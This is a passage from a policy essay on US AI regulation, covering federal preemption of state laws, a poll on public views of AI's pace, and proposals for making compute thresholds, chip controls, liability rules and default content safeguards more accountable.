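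Congress has a much better claim to override the states, because members from every state can vote on the bill. The first draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft gave up state protections for nothing in return. The three-year limit was still a good feature, because the states would have regained their powers if Congress had neglected the subject.

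The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would let states keep stricter laws. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come. Democrats take over the House in January. A floor is useful when evidence of risk arrives late, because a state could respond to a danger that the federal law had missed. But someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen weights. Each law would be stricter in one respect, and a company would want to know before an incident which one to follow.

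### What the polls support

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of US adults held that view. This is good evidence that the public would accept some action, but little evidence of which action they would accept. For example, the 64% could be made up of 24% of all adults who favour strict liability, 22% who favour licences for large developers and 18% who favour a halt. No design would then have the support of even a quarter of the public.

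Politicians face the same choice. Senate Democrats were debating in November how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asked the next Senate leader for a plan that includes outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Outside evaluation is of limited use if testing always comes too late, but a ban wouldn't need to wait for test results. A voter's belief that AI is moving too fast doesn't show which of the two they would prefer.

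A better poll would tell people what each design would require them to give up. Researchers could take a random sample of adults, explain two or three designs and their likely drawbacks and errors, let supporters and critics argue, and then ask participants to choose between each pair. If a majority still supported a design after learning that it might block some medical research or raise prices, lawmakers could fairly claim that the public consented to it. If support fell from 64% to 35%, they would know that people had supported the goal without accepting what that design required.

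### Making each design easier to accept

When risk evaluation can never keep up, a rule that expires unless officials prove it necessary will end for lack of proof. It is better to require a new vote with published reasons, and to keep protections that impose little burden if officials miss the expiry date.

- **Compute triggers.** The legislature should publish its reasons for the number and for the direction in which it may move. Developers need a quick way to dispute the count or show that the model belongs to a harmless category, with a decision in weeks. Outsiders should be able to ask for a missed model to be covered, and get a written answer.
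- **Company size.** Lawmakers should explain why the chosen amount marks a company that can do more harm or bear more duties. An independent body could hear disputes about which spending counts. The amount should expire every few years, so that the legislature has to vote on it again.
- **Chip controls.** Host governments should have a say and see the records from their territory. A court or international panel should hear appeals before anyone disables a chip, except in a short emergency. Any power to disable chips should lapse unless Congress renews it.
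- **Required processes.** Duties to publish should concentrate on facts. Companies should explain in public why they changed a safety framework, and employees and outsiders should be able to challenge a weak one before the regulator. Verifiers should publish their methods, and someone other than the developer should assign them.
- **Liability and insurance.** An insurer that refuses cover should give written reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal to the insurance regulator or buy from an insurer of last resort at a published price. Appeal courts should review very large punitive awards closely, including the estimate of catastrophic risk behind them.
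- **Default safeguards.** The regulator should publish the list of blocked dangers and the evidence for each, and vote on it again at fixed dates. Users should learn when a filter has blocked them and be able to ask a person to reconsider within a few days. A biology student can't prove that a model is harmless, but she can show who she is and what she is working on.
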